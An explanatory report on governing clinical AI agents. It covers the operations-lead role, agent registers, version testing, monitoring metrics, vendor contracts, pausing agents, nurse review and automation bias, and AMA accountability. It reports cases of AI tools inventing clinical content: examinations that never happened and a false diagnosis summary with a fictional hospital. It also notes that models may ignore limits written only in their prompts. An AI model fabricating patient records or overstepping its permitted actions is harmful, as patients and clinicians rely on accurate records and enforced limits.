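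## What does the agent operations lead run?

The agent operations lead is accountable for the agent's daily operation. When the laboratory changes its unit of measurement over a weekend, for example, the lead stops the agent on Monday, sends the results to the nurses and restarts the agent once the data are right. The role is the newest of the five, and most of the evidence that it exists comes from job advertisements.

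### Who does this work now?

The closest match to this role is a job at OnMed, which offers virtual care from walk-in booths. According to OnMed's *AI Operations Lead* (2026), the lead will be responsible for the "uptime, accuracy, and performance" of agents that are meant to run half the company's business operations. One tier of agents does the work, and a second tier checks it and escalates what it can't resolve. The lead reviews the second tier's reports and answers to the chief operating officer.

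OnMed's agents work in areas such as finance, law and human resources, not in patient care. The lead who runs them also builds them, sets the standard for correct output and has to reduce costs. In a clinic, a lead with all these duties would be judging her own work and would have a reason to be lenient, so the clinical safety lead should decide what counts as a correct message about a blood test.

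Ochsner Health's vacancy for an *AI Agent Engineer* is closer to patients. The engineer would build Ochsner's voice and chat agents, write the rules for passing a call to a person, and help the agents meet audit requirements. Ochsner prefers candidates who know how to monitor agents and test updates, but requires neither this knowledge nor work experience. The listed duties don't include pausing an agent.

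Other hospitals use different titles. Baptist Health's *AI Manager* manages AI tools day to day, from intake to monitoring. University Health's *Manager, AI Operational Excellence* (2026) is a process-improvement post that includes AI tools. Vendors are hiring too. Assort Health's *Agent Operations* (2026) has almost the same title as this role. Hippocratic AI, in a vacancy listed by Voice AI Space, expects the new employee to deploy an agent at a health system and train its staff to run it independently within 90 days. These advertisements show that employers want this work done, but they don't show how well people do it.

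Chief health AI officer is a better-known and broader post than agent operations lead. The officer at UC San Diego Health told America's Essential Hospitals that he assesses new tools, oversees their introduction, handles governance and regulation, teaches staff and leads a research laboratory. A Healthcare IT News interview with him is headlined *Accountability for all artificial intelligence used by a health system "lies with the Chief AI Officer"*. In practice, that accountability would mean making sure that every agent has a competent person running it.

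Such posts are becoming more common. University of Utah Health (2026) appointed its first head of health AI transformation, a physician who had been its associate chief medical information officer since 2013. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health system C-suite roles gaining steam* reports that some organisations add the title to an existing IT leader's. *The next health system IT C-suite leader*, also from Becker's Hospital Review, includes a proposal for a "chief observability officer" to oversee monitoring.

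Robeznieks (2024), in *Do health care organizations need a chief AI officer?*, reports that a whole conference panel answered no. One panellist was the chief medical information officer of Baptist Health's medical group, and Baptist Health has also advertised for the AI manager described above. A hospital can reasonably hire an AI manager without a chief AI officer, because an existing executive can take on AI strategy more easily than the daily running of the agents.

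### The register and the agent's own account

The lead can't pause an agent she doesn't know about. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* warns that when departments buy AI separately, nobody sees the risk across the whole organisation. Digital Health Insights reports that about 40% of healthcare organisations have encountered unauthorised AI use. Even without unauthorised tools, a large health system's register can be long. CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, tracks 260 AI tools on one dashboard, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026).

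The inventory that Joyce and colleagues recommend can serve as the register. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies outside health care, also calls for defined permissions, escalation rules and a way to shut an agent down. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) adds an expiry date for every agent. When the workflow owner retires an agent, the operations lead removes its access, because someone could still use a forgotten account to open patients' records.

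Each agent also needs its own account. If the results agent used the nurse's login, the record would show that she had closed the bleeding man's task, and an investigator might believe it. *The Integrator Advantage* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

The agent's account should allow only what the workflow owner has approved. The record system should enforce these limits, because a model might not follow them if they are only written in its prompt. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) also calls for stop points that block unauthorised actions whatever the agent recommends.

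Okta, which sells identity software and so has a commercial interest in the matter, advises hospitals to treat every agent as a distinct identity. The journalist Bresnick recommends much the same, with minimal access and continuous logs. The advice is sensible, but it is not evidence that these controls reduce harm to patients.

Prakash and colleagues simulated hospitals of three sizes over six months to estimate the benefit. Their full set of controls reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance, while a register alone did little about agents that drifted from their approved behaviour. However, the researchers chose the detection rates themselves and gave their own framework the highest, so the ranking follows largely from their assumptions. They say there are no data yet from real hospitals using the framework.

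### Testing a new version

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its prompt, the tools it can use and the data it retrieves. The lead should record them together as one numbered version and keep the previous version ready to restore.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* shows how much difference one of these parts, the underlying model, can make. The software company Canvas Medical and its collaborators tested seven versions of its agent Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into entries in the patient's chart. Clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases. The first four versions differed in their prompts and structure, and their median scores were all 83–84%. When the team switched to newer models, the median rose to about 95%.

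The company was testing its own product, but the result suggests that the biggest change can come from the part a hospital controls least. Although the median score was high, a quarter of the notes from the later versions still scored about 80% or lower. Computing cost about $3,600 per version, and the clinicians spent 919 hours on the criteria and related work, which is more than most clinics could spare.

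A clinic can start with a smaller set of stored cases. For the results agent, the set should include a dangerously low haemoglobin, a result with no unit and a patient with no earlier results. The lead should score these cases separately from routine ones, because one missed emergency is enough to block an update. Passing doesn't prove that the agent is safe, because even if it handles 300 such cases without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

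The lead can therefore introduce the new version gradually, for example by giving it 15 of the day's 300 results for a week while the old version handles the rest. A change to the prompt needs the same care as a new model. OnMed wants its lead to refine prompts every week, which may suit its finance department. In a clinic, weekly changes would require a new round of tests each week, so it makes more sense to group small changes into occasional releases.

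### Keeping a log that someone reads

Noori and colleagues propose a log format that creates a record as soon as the agent calls a model, so the log includes failed calls. Records from the same task share an identifier, and staff or software can add the patient's outcome later. In the haemoglobin case, such a log could show that the agent looked for earlier results, found none, drafted the message anyway and, after the nurse approved it, closed the task.

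Reading the log can also improve how a system runs. Staff in the intensive care unit in Bern complained that the warning model raised many alarms just after patients arrived. Their complaint matched the log, where 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, at similar rates for patients who later deteriorated and those who stayed stable. The hospital stopped sending doctors the alarms from that hour.

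A complete log also contains a lot of private information. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping short records of everything and detailed records only for a sample, risky cases and the period after a major update.

### Four measures, and how each can mislead

A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a monitoring plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA, the American regulator. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework Stanford Health Care uses, which covers system integrity, performance and impact. Using this framework, the lead would check that the results agent is running and receiving data, that its messages are correct, and that patients get their follow-up.

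Checking everything by hand is expensive. WellSpan Health's telephone agent handles more than 140,000 calls a month, and AHA reports that a person reviews every interaction before the agent gets more autonomy. At one minute per call, this would take about 2,300 hours a month, or roughly 15 full-time staff. IHI, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, says most health systems don't have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. They will have to combine small samples with measures that a computer can calculate:

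| Measure | Formula | What a good value can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases escalated | Cases the agent passes to a person ÷ all cases it handles | Urgent cases that the agent didn't recognise |
| Share of outputs corrected | Outputs reviewers change or reject ÷ outputs they review | Careless review |
| Age of the oldest unreviewed case | Current time − time when that case joined the queue | Cases that left the queue without a proper review |
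| Rate of failed actions | Actions that didn't take effect ÷ actions attempted | Actions that took effect but were wrong |

The correction rate is the easiest to misread. Leaving aside changes of style, it equals the share of outputs with an error multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the nurse corrects six of 300 messages a day, or 2%. The agent may have made six mistakes and she caught them all, or it may have made 30 and 24 wrong messages went out. The dashboard looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the lead can have a second clinician check a random sample of approved messages without seeing the first decision.

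The share of cases an agent escalates depends on which cases it receives. If it escalates three of 300 results, the share is 1%. If the clinic then sends it another 200 results, all normal, the share falls to 0.6%, although the agent's judgement hasn't changed. The share can also stay at 1% while the agent escalates the wrong three patients, so somebody has to check a sample of the cases it didn't escalate.

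The age of the oldest case would have looked good in the haemoglobin example, because the man's task left the queue as soon as the nurse approved the message. It would be better to measure the time from when the result arrives to when the patient attends a visit or speaks to a nurse. The lead should also count the cases over the time limit, because one very old case and 50 fairly old ones need different responses.

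The number of failed actions depends on how the software counts retries. In Canvas Medical's tests, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one error, but 99.6% eventually succeeded. The lead needs both figures, because frequent retries can be an early sign of trouble. Retries are also riskier when an agent sends messages, because if the first attempt worked but the confirmation got lost, the patient receives the message twice.

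An action can also succeed technically and still be wrong. AHA describes a tool at Intermountain Health that read a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room and reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". The summary appeared as intended, so a count of failed actions would not have included this error.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when data that a system produces as a by-product can support claims about its quality. The four measures are data of this kind. A sudden change in any of them is a good reason to investigate, but a steady value is weak evidence that patients are safe. Prakash and colleagues propose further measures for a whole group of agents, such as the share with a named owner and the time it takes to remove an old agent's access. These are useful for checking whether the hospital controls its agents, but they don't show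 whether the care is good.

### What the vendor has to supply

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides monitoring between the developer, which tracks the product's stability and changes in its performance, and the organisation that uses it, which checks the safety of the workflow. This works only if the developer tells the organisation about updates so it can test them, and the organisation reports problems the developer can't see, such as patients missing their visits.

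AI Health Pulse, an opinion newsletter, advises chief AI officers to negotiate contract terms on model changes, pauses, shifts in performance and the vendor's role when a model fails. For the results agent, the contract could include these terms:

- The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model or prompt, with a shorter period for urgent security fixes, and keeps the old version available while the clinic tests the new one.
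- If the vendor uses another company's model, it passes on that company's notices.
- The clinic can search the complete activity log and keep a copy when the contract ends.
- Someone at the vendor answers the phone whenever the agent is working, including at night.

The 30 days' notice is a suggestion, and a small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get it. If a vendor won't give any notice, the workflow owner can limit the agent to writing drafts or choose another product.

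If the vendor replaces the model overnight without telling anyone, the agent can start suggesting a visit in six weeks where it used to suggest two. Running the same stored cases every morning is a safer way to catch this than checking the version number in the log, which the vendor may not have updated. Because the agent's answers vary anyway, the lead should run each case several times and compare the results with the normal range.

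Once she confirms a change, the lead stops the agent from sending messages and closing tasks, and asks the vendor to restore the old version. If the old version is no longer available, the agent stays paused until the new one passes the tests. The lead uses the log to list every patient the new version dealt with, and the clinical safety lead decides whom to call back. As with an unannounced change at the laboratory, the vendor is accountable for the missing notice, and the lead is accountable for how quickly she reacted. If the contract didn't require notice, the executive who signed it is also accountable for that omission.

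*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for safely removing a system that fails or loses technical support, for example because its vendor goes out of business.

### Who may pause the agent at night?

The Digital Medicine Society proposes a playbook in which a hospital pauses a faulty model, then recalibrates it and, if necessary, retires it. Pausing an agent takes several steps. Blocking its account stops new actions, but messages already waiting in the patient portal may still go out. The lead has to hold those messages, find half-finished cases, put open tasks back on the nurses' worklist and tell the staff. The lead should rehearse the pause a few times a year and time it.

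If an on-call nurse notices at two in the morning that the agent has told two patients with dangerous results to wait six weeks, she needs to be able to stop it herself, because the operations lead is probably asleep. A reasonable rule lets any clinician on duty in the workflow pause the agent, but requires the operations lead and the clinical safety lead to agree before it restarts. A needless pause usually causes a few hours of delay, and the clinic should never reprimand anyone for it, or the next nurse will hesitate to pause the agent.

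However, a paused agent stops escalating dangerous results. To reduce this risk, the laboratory or the record system can alert the on-call clinician to any haemoglobin result below 7 grams per decilitre, whether or not the agent is running. A technical staff member may also have to work at night. Ochsner Health, for example, has advertised for an agent engineer able to work nights and weekends.

### Can staff still do the work by hand?

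Canada's directive on automated decisions in its federal government requires contingency plans or backup systems in case an automated system is unavailable, as *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) notes. In a clinic, the backup is usually the nurses. After two years with the agent, some of them may never have handled an abnormal result without a draft from it. They may edit a message well but be slow to find results from another laboratory or to decide how soon a patient should come in. Experienced nurses may also get out of practice.

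The lead can test whether the substitute plan is realistic by switching the agent off for half a day each month, with extra staff on duty. The drill also keeps the nurses in practice. At three minutes each, the half-day's 150 results would take seven and a half hours, or two nurses for a morning. If the nurses now need six minutes per result, a full day without the agent takes 30 hours of work instead of 15, and the workflow owner has to find four nurses instead of the two in the plan.

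## Can frontline reviewers catch the agent's errors?

The nurse who reviews the agent's drafts is usually the last person who can stop a wrong message from reaching a patient. For each abnormal result, she has to judge whether the message is correct, whether it leaves out anything important and whether the proposed visit is soon enough. In the haemoglobin example, nothing in the message was false, but without the earlier result the nurse couldn't tell that six weeks was too long to wait.

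### Why the errors are hard to see

If 2% of drafts contain a harmful error, a nurse who approves every draft unread will be right 98% of the time, and each uneventful week gives her more reason to trust the agent. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. The review describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text strengthens the bias, but none of the studies it found tested this directly.

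Reviewers can't catch some errors by reading only the draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) mentions an audit of three commercial AI scribes, two of which wrote up a physical examination for consultations that took place by telephone. Such a note can look normal, so a reviewer has to know that the consultation was by telephone to spot the error.

Missing information is also hard to find, because it leaves no text to check. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a sound note and a copy with one error, and asked AI models to score them. When the error was something added or altered, the models identified the flawed note 79–94% of the time, depending on how the researchers set up the check. For omissions the rate was 50–63%, and guessing would give 50%.

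The effort of checking matters too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The nurse can check the haemoglobin value in a message against the laboratory report in a few seconds, but she may have to phone another laboratory to find older results. She is therefore most likely to skip checking the older results, which would have helped the man with the bleeding bowel.

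### Experiments with wrong advice

The experiment closest to the nurse's job is a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' portal messages. The researchers had planted errors in the drafts. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them, and missed factual errors and omissions at about the same rate. Medical Economics reports that most of the physicians missed critical mistakes.

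People do somewhat better when they can compare a text with its source. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions. In another study, 12 radiologists had the easier task of spotting missing words in text and found 61.8% on average. Individual radiologists found between 42% and 92%, so the number of errors that get through may depend heavily on who is on duty.

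Wrong suggestions can also mislead experts about work they normally do well. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

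| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Training in the use of AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's normal advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Physicians with the normal advice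 scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

The trial has no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline without AI, and wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy well below it. So at least some of the harm comes from the bad advice.

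It is unclear how far these results apply to a working clinic. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in the trial's flawed-advice group, far more often than a clinic would tolerate. Reviewers who rarely see an error may be less alert than the participants were. But nobody's health depended on the experiments, and a nurse with real patients may check more carefully. The experiments also had participants review only diagnoses and text, not actions such as closing a task.

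### When review improved

A second trial tested a way to make physicians more sceptical of AI advice when it was likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians each evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained serious errors that had been inserted deliberately. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a colour-coded accuracy rating (red, amber or green) produced by three AI models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

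This is encouraging, but the true effect could be small, and the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light caused it. In a clinic, a green light on a wrong draft could also make a nurse check less carefully than she would with no light.

Fox and colleagues found a better way to look for omissions, which was to have an AI model list the facts from the consultation and then check whether each one was in the note. A model prompted this way flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the sound ones. The best ordinary design caught 8.3% of the notes with omissions at a similar rate of false alarms. Even the better method missed most of the omissions. The researchers' company also uses AI judges in its own evaluation work. A nurse could use the same idea by checking each message for the previous result, the date of the next visit and the symptoms that should make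 the patient call sooner, rather than asking herself whether anything is missing. Nobody has tested whether this helps nurses.

Reviewers may also do better if they help write the text. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes in dentistry and other health care, reports that approval ratings were highest for notes that clinicians drafted together with AI. But approval is a weak measure, since people may like text simply because they helped write it.

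### The false diagnoses in London

In 2025 a general practice in London put a set of false diagnoses into a patient's record, reportedly after a staff member had found the mistakes. Nolan (2025) reported the case for Fortune in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*. The patient, a healthy man in his mid-twenties who didn't have diabetes, was invited to a diabetic eye screening. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked at his record together.

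The source was a summary labelled as written by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time. The summary didn't mention tonsillitis and instead described chest pain, shortness of breath and probable angina from coronary artery disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes and several medicines with their doses. The document it summarised supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

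Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that a staff member who summarises medical documents had noticed the errors and started to correct them, but was then distracted and saved the original version by mistake. Noble called it a one-off human error and said that a person has to review every document before the practice files it. Anima Health didn't answer Nolan's questions, and Nolan's report cites no independent investigation, so the explanation rests on Noble's account.

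If the account is right, the reviewer detected the errors and the safeguard failed at the next step, so more training in spotting AI mistakes would not have helped. The software could have discarded the original draft as soon as someone began to edit it, or asked for a second confirmation before saving text that a reviewer had marked as wrong. A simple check against a list of real hospitals would have stopped the summary before anyone read it. Calling the case human error is accurate but incomplete, because it blames the reviewer and leaves out the people who designed and chose the software. An NHS employee told Nolan that such mistakes are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

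The patient was also lucky that a nurse asked him about his diabetes. The same employee pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might never have known there was a problem.

### How many errors get through?

In a hypothetical example, an agent produces 1,000 outputs a day, 2% of them contain a harmful error, and reviewers catch 60% of these errors. Reviewers therefore catch 12 of the 20 harmful errors each day and miss 8, which adds up to 2,000 missed errors over 250 working days. At 45 seconds per output, the review takes 12.5 hours a day, which is more than one person can do.

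The assumed 60% catch rate is high. If reviewers caught only a quarter to a third of the errors, as physicians did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, 13 to 15 errors would get through each day.

An error rate of 2% is plausible. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, in which 1.47% contained invented statements. Reviewers judged 44% of those inventions serious enough to affect a patient's care. These serious inventions appeared in about 0.65% of sentences, so a ten-sentence text would have a 6% chance of containing at least one if the errors are independent. Messages to patients may have a different error rate from clinical notes. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians evaluated 356 AI-drafted notes and found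 accidental omissions in 18% of them, but rated most of the errors as mild.

The 45 seconds may also be optimistic. NYU researchers found that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per portal message, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. If 20 seconds is 7% of the time, clinicians still spent more than four minutes on a reply that started from a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all they sent.

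A clinic could save time by reviewing only high-risk outputs. Suppose that it classes 200 of the 1,000 outputs as high-risk, and that these contain 14 of the 20 harmful errors:

| Review plan | Hours per day | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 outputs, 45 seconds each, 60% detection | 12.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 200 high-risk outputs, 45 seconds each, 60% detection | 2.5 | 8.4 | 11.6 |
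| 200 high-risk outputs, 150 seconds each, 85% detection | 8.3 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| The same, but the 200 outputs contain 18 of the errors | 8.3 | 15.3 | 4.7 |

Reviewing fewer outputs at the same speed lets more errors through. If reviewers spend some of the saved time on slower checks that raise detection to 85%, the clinic is almost as safe as before with a third less work. It becomes much safer only if it can predict where the errors are. If the 200 outputs contained only half of the errors, 11.5 errors would get through even with the slower checks.

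An agent that sorts results by how abnormal they are would probably have wrongly classed the haemoglobin case as low-risk, because the value was only slightly low. The clinic should therefore also use warning signs that don't depend on the agent's judgement, such as a patient having no earlier result on file or never opening portal messages. It should also check some of the other 800 outputs. A random sample of 20 a day would include about three harmful errors on average in 20 working days (400 outputs), which is enough to show over a few months whether the sorting works.

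A second reviewer may miss the same errors as the first, because some errors are hard for everyone and because a reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved a draft may relax. If two people each caught 60% of the errors independently, only 3.2 of the 20 would get through, but shared misses raise that number. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict. The paper argues that the same applies to a clinician and an AI model, and that a second check helps only to the extent that it fails on different cases.

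### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers first need enough time, and the workflow owner has to provide it. Limiting the number of drafts a nurse reviews protects her better than telling her to be careful, because she can't follow that instruction on a day with 300 results.

She also needs to see the evidence behind the draft on the same screen, including what the agent looked for and didn't find. An explanation written by the agent is a poor substitute. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The source evidence can also be wrong. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a study of simulated visits, one AI scribe carried 11 of an interpreter's 20 errors into the clinical note and another carried 12. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language couldn't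 catch these errors by comparing the note with what the interpreter said, because the two would match.

Reviewers have to be competent in the clinical task as well as in using AI. Non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, according to the same review of medical education. Reviewers also need a shared definition of an error. *One note in three* (2026), the audit of AI scribes that Fox and colleagues mention, used AI models to verify possible errors in 565 notes. Given the same evidence, the same model confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0% of possible errors, depending only on the instruction. People may be less sensitive to wording, but in a study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only modestly about whether an automated warning pointed to a real error. The clinical safety lead could give reviewers a page of worked examples, such as a message that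 omits a falling trend.

Rejecting a draft has to be a realistic option. If approving takes one click and rejecting means spending five minutes writing a new message while the queue grows, a nurse will approve doubtful drafts. She should be able to send a difficult case to a physician without justifying it at length, and to approve a message but keep the task open.

Finally, reviewers need to find out what they missed. The man with the bleeding might go to another hospital months later, and the nurse would never hear about it. The agent operations lead could add invented cases with known errors to the queue, as long as the software makes it impossible to send them to a patient. If the reviewers catch 24 of 40, their true detection rate is probably between 45% and 74%. The clinic should tell staff about these tests and use the results to improve the drafts, the screen and the workload before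 it considers anyone's performance.

Amoei and colleagues add that clinicians should record their own judgement before they see the AI's. They cite an analysis of 58 cases suggesting that the order also affects the AI. When the model answered after seeing the clinician's diagnoses, it listed all of them in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A model that has seen the clinician's answer is therefore a poor independent check on it.

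The results clinic couldn't do this for every patient without losing most of the time the agent saves. It could use a quicker version, in which the nurse reads the result and the patient's history, decides how soon the patient should be seen, and only then reads the draft. If the nurse's decision differs from the draft, the case goes to a physician. But attempts to make people think harder don't always work. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which "cognitive forcing", a technique meant to counter bias in diagnostic reasoning, failed to reduce medical students' errors.

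### Nurses as first reviewers

Clinics also have to decide who does the reviewing. Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, use the term "verification tax" for the work of checking AI text, and warn that it will fall on physicians by default. They propose that advanced practice nurses, such as nurse practitioners and clinical nurse specialists, review most of it first. These nurses often coordinate care and teach patients about their illness, so they may notice that a message is unsuitable for a particular patient even if the medicine is right. The proposal assigns outputs according to risk:

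| AI output | First reviewer | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and instructions for patients | Advanced practice nurse | Nobody sends a message without a documented human review |
| Drafts of visit notes | Advanced practice nurse, then physician | The draft isn't part of the legal record until a person signs it |
| Low-risk triage under a protocol | Advanced practice nurse | The nurse decides only within the protocol |
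| Suggested diagnoses and tests | Physician | The AI only advises |
| Suggested changes to medicines | Physician or pharmacist | An authorised prescriber reviews every change |
| Orders, prescriptions and referrals | Physician | The AI can't place them itself |

The nurse passes a patient message to a physician if, for example, it implies a new diagnosis or treatment. Miura and colleagues also want clinics to protect the nurses' review time, train them in common AI failures and keep a record of each draft, the edits and the final text. Where there are few advanced practice nurses, senior registered nurses could do the first review.

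The proposal is an opinion article that recommends a pilot as the next step. It acknowledges that the plan could move the extra work from physicians to nurses, and that the rules would need regular audits because AI models and workflows change. There is no evidence yet that advanced practice nurses catch more errors than physicians do. Nurses' knowledge of their patients might help them catch unsuitable advice, but it wouldn't reveal a test result held by a laboratory whose records the clinic can't see.

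When applied to an agent, the limits in the table leave two gaps. First, a documented review can still fail, as it did at the London practice, which required a person to review every document. Second, the list of actions that need a physician doesn't include closing a task. Because closing a task is neither an order nor a referral, a clinic that adopted the table unchanged might let the agent close tasks automatically. The table also classes patient messages as low to moderate risk, which is too low for a message about an abnormal result that nobody will follow up.

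### When the AI is better than the reviewer

Human review can also make results worse. Of the 1,000 outputs in the example, 980 contain no harmful error. If reviewers add a harmful error to one in 82 of these while editing, they create as many errors as the 12 they remove, and the clinic pays for 12.5 hours of work with no gain in safety.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 randomised trial often cited for this view, reports that access to a language model didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Amoei and colleagues also cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which teams of clinicians and language models did not reliably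 outperform the better of the two working alone. Since newer models are more capable, the gap may have grown.

The trial shows that physicians can fail to benefit from good advice available to them. But they used the model as a reference tool and were not asked to approve or reject its answers. The cases were also written summaries that contained the facts needed for a diagnosis, whereas in the results clinic even a better model would have lacked the earlier result. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial found a modest improvement with GPT-4, and that benefits may be larger when physicians have AI training or the workflow is designed for collaboration.

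A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if she makes different mistakes. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which the clinician alone gets 95 wrong and the model alone gets 75 wrong. Both are wrong in 15 of them. If the clinician always overrules the model, there are 95 errors, more than with the model alone. But in 140 cases exactly one of them is right, and the clinic can send these to a second clinician. If the second clinician picks the right answer in 80% of these cases, she makes 28 errors, for a total of 43 with the 15 shared errors. This arrangement beats the model alone as long as she is right in more than about 57% of the disagreements.

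Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure how much its clinicians' errors overlap with a model's on its own cases before it adopts the model. To their knowledge, nobody has published such a comparison, and it would take a lot of work. By their calculation, even if the clinician's and the model's errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would confirm their independence only 3% of the time using the suggested threshold. A small clinic couldn't collect enough cases and would have to rely on larger hospitals or a shared study.

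If good local evidence shows that the agent outperforms the reviewers on a task, as it might for appointment reminders, the workflow owner can drop the approval step and check a sample instead. Reviewers can then focus on cases where they have or can get information the agent lacks. For example, a reviewer handling an abnormal result can phone the patient, who may remember having a blood test somewhere else last year.

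## How do the five roles divide one workflow?

In the results clinic, several people have a say in the same decisions. The workflow owner wants the agent running, the clinical safety lead may want it stopped, and the nurse has to approve messages whoever prevails. They need to apply a rule to decide who is accountable for what before anything goes wrong.

### The American Medical Association's test

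On 13 October 2026, the AMA released a framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. It isn't binding. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, notes that industry groups have been issuing guidance of this kind in the absence of federal regulation. The AMA's central principle is that an AI system should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it by performing well. Kallur, in a summary for the National Law Review, lists four questions for health care providers:

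- What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
- What shows that it can perform this function, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, and under what conditions?
- Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

Even the question about function takes some thought, because the agent at the results clinic does more than draft messages and propose visits. It also closes tasks on the worklist. An open task reminded nurses to keep an eye on the patient, so closing it ends a kind of monitoring. Staff might leave this out of their answer, but the AMA's examples of clinical functions include monitoring, along with documentation, triage, recommendations and diagnosis.

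To assign responsibility, the AMA tells providers to consider each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. In the haemoglobin example, the nurse had the authority to approve the message, but she didn't control whether the task was closed. She also didn't know about the earlier result and could have found it only by phoning another laboratory. The workflow owner had set the rule that let the agent close tasks, could have changed it in an afternoon, and knew that some patients don't read their messages. By this test, the owner is much more responsible than the nurse.

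The test has two weaknesses. It could reward owners for never asking what might go wrong, because they would then know little about the risks. A clinic should therefore count what someone in that job should have found out. The criteria can also identify different people. The vendor probably knows most about how the model fails, while the clinic controls what the model may do, and Kallur's summary doesn't rank the criteria.

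### Recommending, authorising and executing

The test is easier to apply when each of the agent's actions is split into three parts: recommending it, authorising it and carrying it out. In the haemoglobin example, the nurse thought she was authorising a message and a visit, but the software also treated her click as permission to close the task.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for emergency and intensive care that separates the parts more clearly. At each step, such as choosing the next test, a model gives a probability for every option. A separate program, the controller, then applies fixed rules. It carries out the most probable action, and it orders a particular test if the probability that the patient needs it reaches 0.5. The system logs the question, the information available, the probabilities and the rule, so a reviewer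 can return to any step and ask the model the same question again.

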